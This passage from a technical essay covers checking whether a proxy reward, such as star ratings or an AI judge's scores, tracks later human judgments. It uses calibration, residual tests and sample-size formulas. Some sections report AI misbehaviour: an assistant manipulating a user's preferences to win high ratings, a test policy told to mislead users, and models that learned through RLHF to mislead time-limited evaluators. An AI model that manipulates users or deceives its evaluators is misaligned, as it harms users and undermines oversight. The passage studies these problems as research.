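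Choi and colleagues show that the judged outputs establish little without an assumption about the unjudged ones. If the shop gets the 37.1% response rate from *Living with AI Companions*, and 70% of those who answer say yes, the share of all customers who are happy could range from 0.371 × 0.70 = 0.26, if everyone else is unhappy, to 0.26 + 0.63 = 0.89, if everyone else is happy. The proxy's 0.82 lies inside this range. The gap would vanish only if about 89% of the people who didn't answer were happy.

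The shop can compare the chat ratings of people who answered the later survey with those of people who didn't, but customers who gave the same chat rating may still have had different experiences afterward. *Living with AI Companions* used a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the results to match. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people answer but not what they say. The shop could create such a variable by offering a larger payment to randomly chosen customers, but this fails if the payment makes their answers more generous.

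In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated the problem with a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strongly satisfaction affected who responded. Correcting for response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough knowledge of those rates. Without it, every correction they tried was off by 22 to 33 points, because different combinations of quality and response rates fit the data equally well.

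The claim that operators can get the necessary information directly from their feedback channel seems doubtful. A surplus of thumbs-down might mean that the system is bad, or that unhappy users respond more often. To tell which, the operator would have to follow up with a random sample of the users who gave no feedback.

### Bounding the proxy's bias

None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, but the shop can calculate how badly they would have to fail to explain the gap. Rearranging the first equation gives b_R = gap + b_Y. If the gap is 0.12 and the judgment's bias is at most 0.05 in either direction, the proxy's bias is between 0.07 and 0.17, so the proxy is too high. If the judgment could be wrong by 0.15, the range is −0.03 to 0.27, which includes zero, so the proxy may be unbiased.

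Sampling error widens these ranges. The 70% share, from 400 customers, has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or about 0.023. The 82% comes from all the chats, so the shop can treat it as exact. Extending each end of the narrower range by 1.96 standard errors gives 0.025 to 0.215, which still excludes zero. With only 100 customers, the range would be −0.02 to 0.26, which includes zero. Adding more customers would narrow the range toward 0.07 to 0.17, but not beyond it.

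The shop could also report how biased customers' judgments could be before its conclusion no longer held. With 400 customers, this is 0.12 − 0.045 = 0.075. Readers who think customers are too harsh by 0.10 will not be convinced, but they can see what the disagreement is about.

The limit of 0.05 has to come from somewhere, and outside evidence on error rates is a better source than intuition. Chen and colleagues show that if judges approve at least a share a of good outputs and reject at least a share b of bad ones, then

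(r + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ r/a,

with both ends kept between 0 and 1. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, an approval rate of 70% puts θ between 0.625 and 0.778. The proxy is then too high by 0.04 to 0.195. Allowing for sampling error in the 70% raises the upper limit for θ to about 0.83, which is just enough to let a proxy of 0.82 be accurate.

### What a third measurement buys

**Items of known quality.** If experts can establish which advice was good in some chats, the shop can estimate the customers' error rates and correct for them. Suppose the experts identify 100 good chats and 100 bad ones, and customers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Solving the approval equation for θ gives

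θ = (r − α)/(s − α) = (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.71.

The estimated bias of the proxy is 0.82 − 0.71, or about 0.11. Its standard error is about 0.048, twice the uncorrected standard error, because the error rates are also estimates. The bias is still 2.2 standard errors from zero. Surveying more customers could not bring the standard error below about 0.035 unless the experts also checked more chats.

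The new assumptions are that the experts are right and that customers make errors as often on these chats as on others. The second is risky because experts can judge easy chats more readily, and customers may make fewer errors on those. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. They gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 judgments, but repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases when they saw a pair again after a long delay. The results on identical pairs show that the raters were paying attention, but not that they were accurate on harder pairs.

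For star ratings, a second panel gives the shop a third average, but each of the three has its own unknown bias. As with the tone weights, the shop can learn that the panels disagree, but not which one is right.

Yes-or-no judgments provide more information if the three judges make independent errors. Let θ be the share of advice that is good, and let Δᵢ be the difference between judge i's approval rates for good and bad advice. The covariance between judges i and j is then θ(1 − θ)·Δᵢ·Δⱼ. Two judges give only one covariance, which isn't enough to separate their accuracies. Three judges give three covariances, and the rate at which all three say yes supplies the remaining information needed to find θ, provided each judge is better than chance.

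In the shop, the same person gives the chat rating and the after-use rating, and may hold the same false belief both times. Adding a second panel of experts doesn't make those two ratings independent. Adjusting for observed features, as Egami and Shin do, doesn't either, because the shop can't observe the belief.

More judges can still be useful when their bias is known to differ from the target. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulates panels of 20 AI judges with a shared bias, combined with 100 or 400 human labels. Even judges whose standard was the opposite of the human one did no harm, because the human labels showed that their scores should be reversed. The error grew only when the judges were near-copies of each other and their standard was partly or wholly unrelated to the human one, and at worst it roughly doubled. But the human labels define the right answer in these simulations,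 so the method can't correct bias in the human labelers.

### Why the later opinion should count for more

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that a later judgment has no special authority. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead of helping her eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, and she rates the assistant highly, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

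Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Judging everything by the final preferences lets the AI influence them freely. The other seven rules either permit undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that when people's values change through drift or choice, rather than learning, the new values are no better informed than the old ones. On this view, a gap between early and late ratings may show only that the person's values changed.

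The objection is right about changed values, but the shop's test doesn't need later opinions to have authority in general. A customer who discovers that her blender doesn't crush ice still wants crushed ice. Her values haven't changed, but her later rating deserves more weight because she knows one more relevant fact. The danger of influence is greatest when an AI trains on the after-use ratings. The shop keeps those ratings out of training, which removes the direct incentive to influence them, although some of that incentive will return if the shop tests many versions and releases only those that pass.

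This reply is weaker for a tutor, a careers adviser or a therapy chatbot, because changing what people want may be part of its job. Carroll and colleagues propose, among other rules, allowing influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to hold. That is too strict for most purposes, but a developer can adapt the idea. People could write down what they want before using the system, then later rate the result against both that description and what they want at that point. If both ratings are much lower than the proxy's score, the evidence against the reward doesn't depend on which version of the person the developer trusts. If only the second rating is low, the person may have changed their mind.

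## Running the test on a new policy

Once the shop has chosen a later judgment that it is prepared to trust, it can run the test. The fullest published procedure is in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where Landesberg and Narayan use it to check cheap AI judges against more expensive labels. For the shop, the steps are:

1. Collect after-use ratings for a random sample of purchases made with the earlier assistant.
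2. Fit the calibration function to these purchases, so that it predicts the after-use rating from the stars.
3. Collect after-use ratings for an *audit sample*, a random sample of purchases made with the new assistant.
4. Subtract the predicted rating from the actual one to get each purchase's residual.
5. Test whether the mean residual is zero.
6. If the test passes, keep using the calibration function for the new assistant. If it fails, refit the function with the new assistant's purchases, or stop using stars to make claims about the new assistant's absolute quality.

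The samples in steps 1 and 3 have to be random. The page for the accompanying software, *CJE*, lists this as an assumption the software cannot check.

### Fitting the calibration function

Landesberg and Narayan use *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that the expected after-use rating never falls as the stars rise. The fitted function has the smallest sum of squared errors of all functions with this property. A straight line would assume that every extra star adds the same amount to the expected rating.

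The calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose the shop has ten rated purchases from the earlier assistant:

| Stars | After-use ratings | Average | Calibration function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

The averages rise through the four-star group and then fall for the five-star group. Whenever a group's average is lower than the previous group's, the shop merges the two groups and gives both the average of their combined ratings. The seven ratings in the four-star and five-star groups add up to 28, so both groups get 4.00. If the merged value had been below 3.00, the shop would have merged the three-star group as well. Merging doesn't change the overall average, which is 3.6 for both the actual and the fitted ratings.

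Merging can hide a problem, though. With seven customers, a fall from 4.33 to 3.75 could easily be chance. With thousands, it would suggest a problem with the stars, but isotonic regression would still produce a flat line, so the shop should look at the raw averages first.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend a more flexible, two-stage version. The first stage fits a smooth curve, which can rise and fall, to the score and other features such as response length. The second ranks the items by the curve's predictions and applies isotonic regression to the ranks. In their main experiment, adding length raised the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. A team testing for a bias towards long answers should still leave length out.

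### Testing ten purchases

Now suppose the audit sample also contains ten purchases:

| Stars | Predicted rating | After-use ratings | Residuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4, 3, 3 | 0, −1, −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2 |

The new assistant averages 4.5 stars, compared with 4.0 for the earlier one. The calibration function therefore predicts that the average after-use rating will rise from 3.6 to 3.9, but the average falls to 3.4. The residuals add up to −5, so their mean is −0.5.

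The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.85, which gives a standard error of 0.85/√10, or 0.27. The mean is 1.86 standard errors below zero. With ten observations, the test rejects at the 5% level if the mean is more than 2.26 standard errors from zero, so it doesn't reject here. Half a star is a large shortfall, but ten ratings are too few to distinguish it from chance.

### Error in the calibration function

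The standard error of 0.27 does not include the uncertainty in the calibration function, whose prediction of 4.00 is the average of only seven ratings. That prediction has its own standard error of about 0.30. The two samples contain different customers, so the variances add, and the total standard error is about 0.40.

The same correction matters for the shop's 400 purchases, where the mean residual was −0.15 with a standard error of 0.06. Suppose the shop fitted its calibration function to 1,000 earlier purchases with a similar mix of star ratings. The total standard error is then about 0.071, and the p-value rises from 0.012 to 0.035. If the shop used only 400 earlier purchases, the p-value is 0.08 and it no longer rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

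For more complicated calibration functions, Landesberg and Narayan use the bootstrap, as the shop could for its tone weights. Their bootstrap is *clustered*, meaning that in each of 2,000 rounds they draw whole prompts at random and keep all the answers to a prompt together. They do this because a confusing prompt can lead to poor answers from every policy. They refit the calibration function in each round, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

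When Landesberg and Narayan treated the calibration function as exact, only 15% to 52% of their 95% intervals for a policy's average contained the true value. Refitting the function for each bootstrap sample and correcting for bias raised that share to between 93% and 99%.

Isotonic regression's residuals always average zero on the data used to fit it, so they can't show how well it predicts new ratings. To get residuals that do show this for the earlier assistant, the shop can use *cross-fitting*. It divides its rated purchases into five groups, fits the function to four of them, predicts the ratings in the fifth, and repeats until it has predicted every group. In the ten-purchase example, the function predicts the two-star customer's rating perfectly, but only because that rating determined the prediction. If the shop fits the function without that customer, the lowest fitted value is 3.00,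 and the customer's residual is −1 instead of 0. Landesberg and Narayan put all the answers to a prompt in the same group, so that no answer helps to predict another answer to the same prompt.

The shop should also keep the audit sample out of the calibration data. Persson and colleagues ran simulations in which the treatment had an effect that the proxy missed, and they used one calibration function for both arms of the experiment. The calibrated estimate was off by only about 40% of that effect, because the function absorbed the rest. If the shop fitted its function to both assistants' purchases, the residuals could understate the problem in the same way.

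### Why the calibration can fail on identical requests

The calibration function can fail when customers start asking about different things. Landesberg and Narayan point out that it can also fail when the requests are identical, because the new policy answers them differently.

Suppose that f(4) is 4.0 and f(5) is 4.3, and that customers gave the earlier assistant five stars instead of four when its advice was more accurate. The new assistant gives the same advice in a warmer tone, and some customers who would have given four stars now give five. If these customers make up a third of its five-star chats and their after-use ratings still average 4.0, the average for all five-star chats is 4.2. The mean residual for those chats is therefore −0.1, although neither the requests nor the advice has changed. The residual is negative because a warm tone can now raise a rating to five stars, and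 the calibration function accounts only for the effect of better advice.

Giving more weight to requests that have become more common wouldn't solve this. To rule out a change in requests as the cause, Landesberg and Narayan have every policy answer the same prompts. The shop can't ask a customer to make the same purchase twice, but it can randomly assign customers to the old or new assistant so that both get a similar mix of requests.

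### Reusing, refitting or withholding

If the test passes with a narrow confidence interval around zero, the shop can use stars to predict the new assistant's average after-use rating. If the interval is wide, the result is inconclusive, which *CJE* reports as a separate verdict. In the ten-purchase example, the interval includes both zero and a shortfall of a whole star, so the shop shouldn't count the result as a pass.

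If the test fails, the shop can correct the average by adding the mean residual to the prediction. If the stars from all 10,000 of the new assistant's chats predict an average of 4.08 and the mean residual in the audit sample is −0.15, the corrected estimate is 3.93. Landesberg and Narayan recommend refitting the function or withholding the claim instead, because this correction fixes only the average.

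The shop should also withhold claims when the new assistant's scores fall outside the range of the calibration data. Isotonic regression is flat beyond the lowest and highest scores in that data. The earlier ten purchases include no one-star chats, so the function would predict 2.00 for a one-star chat without any evidence. By default, Landesberg and Narayan withhold claims about absolute quality if more than 5% of the new policy's scores are out of range and the function is flat at the ends.

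Many proxies are scores from an AI judge, and replacing the judge can also make an old calibration function useless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items and scoring them with the new judge before using it for anything important. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, recalibrating is enough. If the ranking of the items has changed, the developer should rescore the old outputs with the new judge. If the new judge can no longer tell the items apart, the developer should withhold its scores.

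### Prentice's criterion in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome that matters takes too long to observe in a trial. They measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as a scan or a blood test, and need to know whether it can stand in for the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making* explains that, under the definition the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, a surrogate is valid if a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome.

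The main condition is that the surrogate captures everything the treatment does to the outcome. In the shop's terms,

Y is independent of π, given R and X,

where Y is the after-use rating, π is the choice of assistant, R is the star rating and X is what the shop knew about the customer beforehand. If we know a customer's stars and background, learning which assistant they used should tell us nothing more about their after-use rating.

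This condition is much stricter than a mean residual of zero. Suppose half the new assistant's chats get four stars and half get five, with f(4) = 4.0 and f(5) = 4.3. If the actual average after-use ratings are 3.8 and 4.5, the residuals are −0.2 and +0.2. These cancel, so the assistant passes the mean residual test, but it doesn't meet Prentice's criterion. If a later version has the same residuals at each star level but gets four stars in 80% of chats and five in the rest, its mean residual will be −0.12. The criterion would also fail if the averages matched f at every star level but the new assistant made after-use ratings more variable.

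If Prentice's criterion holds and the calibration function is correct, the mean residual must be zero. A rejection is therefore evidence against the criterion too, but a pass doesn't establish it. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the mean residual separately in each tenth of the score range to look for errors that cancel. Checking by subject also helps. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), several AI judges looked reasonably well calibrated when all subjects were combined, which could hide substantial errors within individual subjects.

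Prentice's criterion is hard to use in practice. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies it to a multiple sclerosis drug, with relapses in the first year as the surrogate for worsening disability over two years. Four conditions must hold:

- The drug has a significant effect on disability.
- The drug has a significant effect on relapses.
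- Relapses and disability are significantly correlated.
- The drug's effect on disability is no longer significant after adjusting for relapses.

The last condition treats a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, so a small trial can meet it just by having too little statistical power. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

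The weaker condition is enough to predict one version's average after-use rating. The shop needs something closer to Prentice's criterion if it wants to keep training on stars and trust the results for versions it hasn't audited.

### The surrogate index

Landesberg and Narayan took the idea of calibrating a readily available score to a harder-to-measure outcome from the *surrogate index*, which Susan Athey and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines the index as a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-run measurements and background characteristics. For example, an online service might use historical data to predict a customer's spending over two years from their first month's visits and purchases. After a one-month experiment, it would compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups and use the difference to estimate the two-year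 effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions. In the shop's terms, they are:

- **Unconfoundedness:** given what the shop knows about customers beforehand, which assistant they get is unrelated to how they would have rated either one. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** given the short-run measurements and the customer's background, the choice of assistant says nothing more about the outcome. This is Prentice's condition.
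- **Comparability:** the relationship between the short-run measurements and the outcome is the same in the historical data and in the experiment.

Adding more short-run measurements makes surrogacy more plausible, because it leaves the treatment fewer ways to affect the outcome without affecting any of them. But the measurements and the outcome may still have common causes, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, easily pleased customers may give high ratings both at the end of the chat and after use. Stars then predict after-use ratings well, even if getting a customer to give more stars doesn't make them more satisfied later. The index would overestimate the benefit of an assistant that earns extra stars by being charming. In the worst case, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, a change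 improves the short-run measure but makes the long-run outcome worse.

A surrogate index can estimate long-term effects well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares an index's estimated effects on revenue over 18 months with the actual effects. The two were indistinguishable after the first month of data. Choosing whom to target by short-run revenue alone (one to six months) did not detectably beat the existing policy.

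The two methods differ mainly in when the true outcome becomes available. Analysts normally use a surrogate index because they have no long-run outcomes from the experiment, so they must assume surrogacy and comparability. Landesberg and Narayan collect a small number of trusted labels from each new policy to test whether the average prediction is right. For the shop, collecting these labels means waiting thirty days.

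### The experiment on 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tried the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Five policies answered every prompt:

- the base policy, Llama 3.3 70B, which provided the calibration data
- a clone with the same model and instructions but a different random seed
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- the base model with instructions to imagine parallel universes and choose the response that most improves the user's life
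- the base model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave the cheap scores, and GPT-5 gave the trusted labels at about 16 times the cost. Both scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1.

The test covered the four policies other than the base, with a significance threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125 to correct for running four tests. The clone, the larger model and the parallel-universe policy passed. The deliberately unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 (p < 0.001), which means its calibrated scores were far too high.

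The raw scores estimated absolute quality poorly. In 50 repetitions, none of the 95% confidence intervals built directly from GPT-4.1-nano's average scores contained GPT-5's average. These intervals allow for sampling error but not for the difference between the two judges' scales, so more data only narrows them around the wrong number. The raw averages still ranked 90.9% of policy pairs correctly. In a corrected rerun on the *CJE* page, the software's default calibrated intervals contained the reference value 93.9% of the time, or 95.6% with response length included.

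Landesberg and Narayan say that the unhelpful policy's failure did not affect the rankings because its corrected value, about 0.48, was well below the other policies' 0.75. But 0.48 is more likely the uncorrected estimate, which would make the policy's true score about 0.17. If 0.48 were the value after subtracting 0.31, the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79, which would have put the unhelpful policy above the others.

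### A model that judged its own code

A second experiment used 257 short programming problems, with automated tests as the trusted labels. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each piece of code would pass, and the researchers calibrated its estimates on code by GPT-4o. Code that GPT-4o wrote under two other sets of instructions passed the mean residual test. Code that GPT-4o-mini had written itself failed that test, with a mean residual of −0.065 (p = 0.006), and so did deliberately buggy code, with a mean residual of −0.280.

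Landesberg and Narayan attribute the −0.065 to a model judging its own work, and advise against this without an audit. Self-preference is plausible, but the pass rates suggest a simpler explanation, that the judge couldn't tell working code from broken code. GPT-4o's code passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's passed 80.9%, a difference of exactly 0.065, so the calibrated judge predicted the same pass rate for both and missed the whole drop in quality, as such a judge would. On code, the researchers also report an accuracy index of only 0.05, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Having another model judge the same code would help to separate the two explanations.

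The two versions that passed had pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%, almost the same as the base policy's. A judge that predicted 87.4% for every piece of code would have passed both tests. When a new policy is about as good as the old one, passing the test is weak evidence that the proxy can detect a change in quality. The shop can check the calibration function for this problem. If it is nearly flat, the stars carry little information about after-use ratings.

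### Evidence from human judgments

The Chatbot Arena experiment shows that the procedure can detect a large difference between two AI judges, but not that it can detect a difference between a proxy and people. The *CJE* page says that the study is not human validation. GPT-5 got the same instructions and information as the cheap judge, so if a fluent but false answer fooled both models, the residuals would not show it. The shop's customers have an advantage over GPT-5 here because they have used the product.

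The failing policy was also an easy case, because it was instructed to mislead people and anyone who read a few of its answers would probably have noticed. The shop is worried about policies trained to raise the judge's score, and none of the five policies was trained that way.

The *CJE* developers ran the software on 29,511 physician-graded records from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Before calibration, two AI judges were overconfident by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. After calibration with 5% of the physicians' labels, the estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the physicians' overall result, according to the *CJE* page. This was a single retrospective run, and the calibration labels came from the same pool as the result they predicted, so it didn't test whether the calibration carries over to a new policy.

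Using experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, Persson and colleagues found that a language model's raw outputs recovered only 39% of the treatment effect measured in people. A flexible calibration function closed the gap, but they conclude that a new treatment still needs human outcomes.

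## How many judgments are needed and which errors go unseen

Ten purchases were too few to tell a half-star shortfall from chance. Before collecting ratings, the shop can work out how many it needs, which depends on how much the residuals vary and how small a shortfall it wants to detect.

### The sample-size formula

Let σ be the standard deviation of the residuals and n the number of judgments, so that the standard error of the mean residual is σ/√n. At the 5% level, the test rejects if the mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true mean is Δ, 80% of samples give a mean above Δ minus 0.84 standard errors. The test has 80% power when that point falls exactly on the rejection threshold:

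Δ − 0.84·σ/√n = 1.96·σ/√n.

Solving for n gives

n = (2.8·σ/Δ)².

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25. Detecting a shift of 0.05 takes (2.8 × 0.25/0.05)² = 14² = 196 judgments. With 50 judgments, the smallest shift that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 × 0.25/√50, or about 0.10. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many judgments.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 labels per policy for the mean residual test. When σ is 0.25, 50 labels are enough to detect a shift of 0.10, and 200 are enough to detect a shift of 0.05. That was plenty for their deliberately unhelpful policy, whose mean residual was −0.31, but not for the −0.065 they found when a model judged its own code. About 81% of that code passed its tests, and a pass-or-fail label with that average has a standard deviation of 0.393, so detecting the shift reliably takes about 287 labels. The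 shop's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, so it needs 502 ratings to detect a shortfall of 0.15 stars with 80% power. With 200 ratings the power is about 42%, and with 50 it is about 14%.

If the shop tests four assistants and lowers its significance threshold to 0.0125, the number of judgments needed rises from 196 to 279. Error in the calibration function also limits how small a shortfall the shop can detect, however large the audit sample. If the shop fitted the function to 1,000 earlier purchases, the function's predictions have a standard error of about 0.038 stars. Even with unlimited new ratings, the smallest shortfall the shop could detect with 80% power would be about 0.11 stars.

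A proxy that predicts the judgments well reduces how many are needed. If the calibrated scores explain a share R² of the variance in the judgments, the residuals have only 1 − R² of that variance. With an R² of 0.3, the shop needs 30% fewer judgments than it would if the stars had no predictive value. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate an average rating, and finds that it reduces the number of human reviews needed even when R² is modest. Its method assumes one human rater per item and doesn't account for unreliable raters.

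*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the formula n ≈ 2.63/δ² for the number of judgments needed to detect a preference with 90% power when judges choose between two answers. Here δ is the difference between the winning share and 50%. If people prefer one model's answers 56% of the time, detecting that preference takes about 731 judgments. In Chatbot Arena data, 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 judgments had a δ of 0.10 or less, which by this formula takes at least 263 judgments to detect.

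Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting the estimate into the formula. This is risky because the estimate can be far off. In Lee's example, the 56% comes from a pilot of 50 judgments, so the 95% confidence interval for δ runs from about −0.08 to 0.20. If δ is 0.20, 66 judgments are enough, but if it is near zero, no practical number is. The shop should use a pilot only to estimate σ, and set Δ to the smallest shortfall that would change its decision.

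### More items or more raters

If experts judge the chats, the shop can pay several of them to rate each one. Split the variance of a residual into a part that differs between chats, B, and a part that differs between raters of the same chat, W. With n chats and k raters per chat, the variance of the mean residual is

B/n + W/(n·k).

Extra raters reduce only the part with W in it. Suppose B is 0.0225 and W is 0.04, which add up to the 0.0625 implied by a standard deviation of 0.25. The shop could spend 196 judgments in several ways:

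| Chats | Raters per chat | Standard error | Shift detected with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.021 | 0.058 |
| 49 | 4 | 0.026 | 0.072 |

For a fixed number of judgments, one rater per chat is best. More raters make sense when preparing a chat is expensive. If each new chat costs c to prepare and each rating costs r, the cheapest number of raters is about

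k = √((W/B)·(c/r)).

Suppose collecting the product data costs $18 per chat and each rating costs $2. The formula gives k = √(1.78 × 9) = 4. To detect a shift of 0.05, the shop could use one rater for each of 196 chats, which costs $3,920, or four raters for each of 102 chats, which costs $2,652. Adding a second rater per chat saves money whenever (W/B)·(c/r) is greater than 2.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. The table differs because it covers a simple average. Some other measures, such as how often a model matches the majority verdict, depend on knowing each item's majority verdict accurately, and a single rating is an unreliable estimate of it.

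The formula also assumes that every rating comes from a different person. If five experts share all 196 chats and their personal strictness has a standard deviation of 0.05, their differences add a standard error of 0.05/√5, or 0.022. This exceeds the 0.018 from all other sources and raises the detectable shift from 0.05 to about 0.08. More chats won't reduce this added error, but more experts will. Using the same five experts for the calibration data also helps, because their strictness then cancels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar effect. When its simulations included each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

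### Local power and directions without any

With enough data, a test of the mean detects any fixed shift, so statisticians compare tests by their *local power*, which is their power against errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. For example, the mean residual test has 80% power against a shift of 0.05 with 196 judgments, 0.025 with 784 and 0.005 with 19,600.

Local power depends on both the size and the direction of the error. The direction is the error's pattern, such as scores that are too high for blenders and too low for kettles by the same amount. Holly (1982), in *A Remark on Hausman's Specification Test*, compared the power of Hausman's test and more conventional tests. Davidson and MacKinnon (1987), in *Testing for Consistency Using Artificial Regressions*, explained when their power differs.

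Suppose the shop's reward model leaves out five features of a reply. A conventional test adds all five and checks whether their weights are all zero. A Hausman test checks only whether leaving them out changes the weights already in the model. The two tests are equivalent if the shop compares at least five of the weights already in the model and a technical condition holds, roughly that the omissions distort those weights.

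If the shop compares only the tone weight, the Hausman test has one degree of freedom and the conventional test has five. When the omissions affect the tone weight as strongly as possible, the conventional test needs about 63% more data than the Hausman test to reach 80% power. But the Hausman test has no local power against omissions that leave the tone weight unchanged, even if they make the reward worse in other ways.

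Newey (1985) showed in *Generalized method of moments specification testing* that for every test built on a fixed list of averages, there are some errors for which its power does not approach 100%, however large the sample. The mean residual test uses only one average. If a group makes up a share p of purchases and its scores are off by d, the test responds only to the sum of p·d over all groups. It therefore misses any combination of errors for which that sum is zero, and with ten groups there are infinitely many such combinations. The shop can make the test sensitive to one of them by adding an average that responds to it, but only if it has thought of that combination beforehand.

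Sueishi (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity*, proves that for small errors, the directions a standard specification test can detect are separate from the directions that bias the efficient estimate.

The pooled estimate of the shop's tone weight is 0.87 times the estimate from the immediate answers plus 0.13 times the estimate from the later ones. The test uses only the difference between these two estimates, so it misses any error they share. If the immediate estimate is 0.04 too high and the later one is 0.26 too low, the test measures the full difference of 0.30, even though the pooled estimate is almost exactly right.

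So neither a rejection nor a pass shows whether the pooled estimate is right, unless the shop assumes something the test can't check, such as that the later answers are accurate.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose half of the purchases are blenders, with scores 0.10 too high, and half are kettles, with scores 0.10 too low. The mean residual is zero, so the test rejects 5% of the time, however many judgments the shop collects. If 60% of purchases are blenders, the mean residual is −0.02, and detecting it takes 1,225 judgments.

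Testing the groups separately takes far fewer judgments. With a threshold of 0.025 for each of the two tests, the shop needs 60 judgments per group to detect errors of 0.10 with 80% power, or 120 in total. With ten groups and a threshold of 0.005 for each test, it needs 84 per group, or 840 in total. A random sample would have to include 1,680 purchases to contain 84 from a group that makes up 5% of sales. The shop can instead draw 84 purchases at random from each group, then weight the groups by their share of sales when it calculates the overall mean.

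### Rare, severe errors

Now suppose 99% of the scores are right and 1% are too high by 0.5, perhaps because the assistant sometimes recommends an appliance with the wrong voltage. The mean residual is −0.005, and detecting it takes (2.8 × 0.25/0.005)², or 19,600 judgments. An audit of 200 would contain about two of these recommendations, too few to shift the mean by an amount distinguishable from noise.

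Counting large negative residuals still requires many judgments. If residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 2.3% of correctly scored outputs have a residual below −0.5 by chance. The severe errors raise the overall share to about 2.8%, and detecting that difference would take about 8,000 judgments.

The shop can do much better by checking each of these outputs against the product data. In a sample of 600 judged outputs, about 17 would have residuals below −0.5, and about three of those would contain severe errors. If the checks reliably identify severe errors, the shop has a 95% chance of finding at least one. This doesn't measure the error rate precisely, but the shop may only need to know that such errors occur.

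Knowing which chats are likely to contain errors also reduces the number of judgments needed. If all the voltage errors occur among the 5% of chats about imported appliances, 20% of those chats have them. The mean residual in that group is −0.10, and about 80 judgments are enough to detect it. Lee proves a related result for comparisons between models. Concentrating judgments on certain types of prompt helps when the models differ mainly on those types, but when the difference is spread thinly across many types, no allocation does much better than sampling each type in proportion to its use.

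### Errors that the proxy and the judges share

If the later judges share a fraction k of the proxy's bias, only 1 − k of the bias appears in the gap, and the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − k)². Detecting a bias of 0.05 takes 196 judgments when k is 0, 784 when k is 0.5, and 19,600 when k is 0.9. When k is 1, no number of judgments can detect the bias.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed how this can happen in ordinary training. They compared two small language models before and after RLHF. One answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

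For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Evaluators then judged outputs for 250 randomly chosen questions or problems in each task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers compared the verdicts with more reliable standards, using the answers chosen by several readers without a time limit for the questions and a full set of tests, averaging 34 per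 program, for the programs.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
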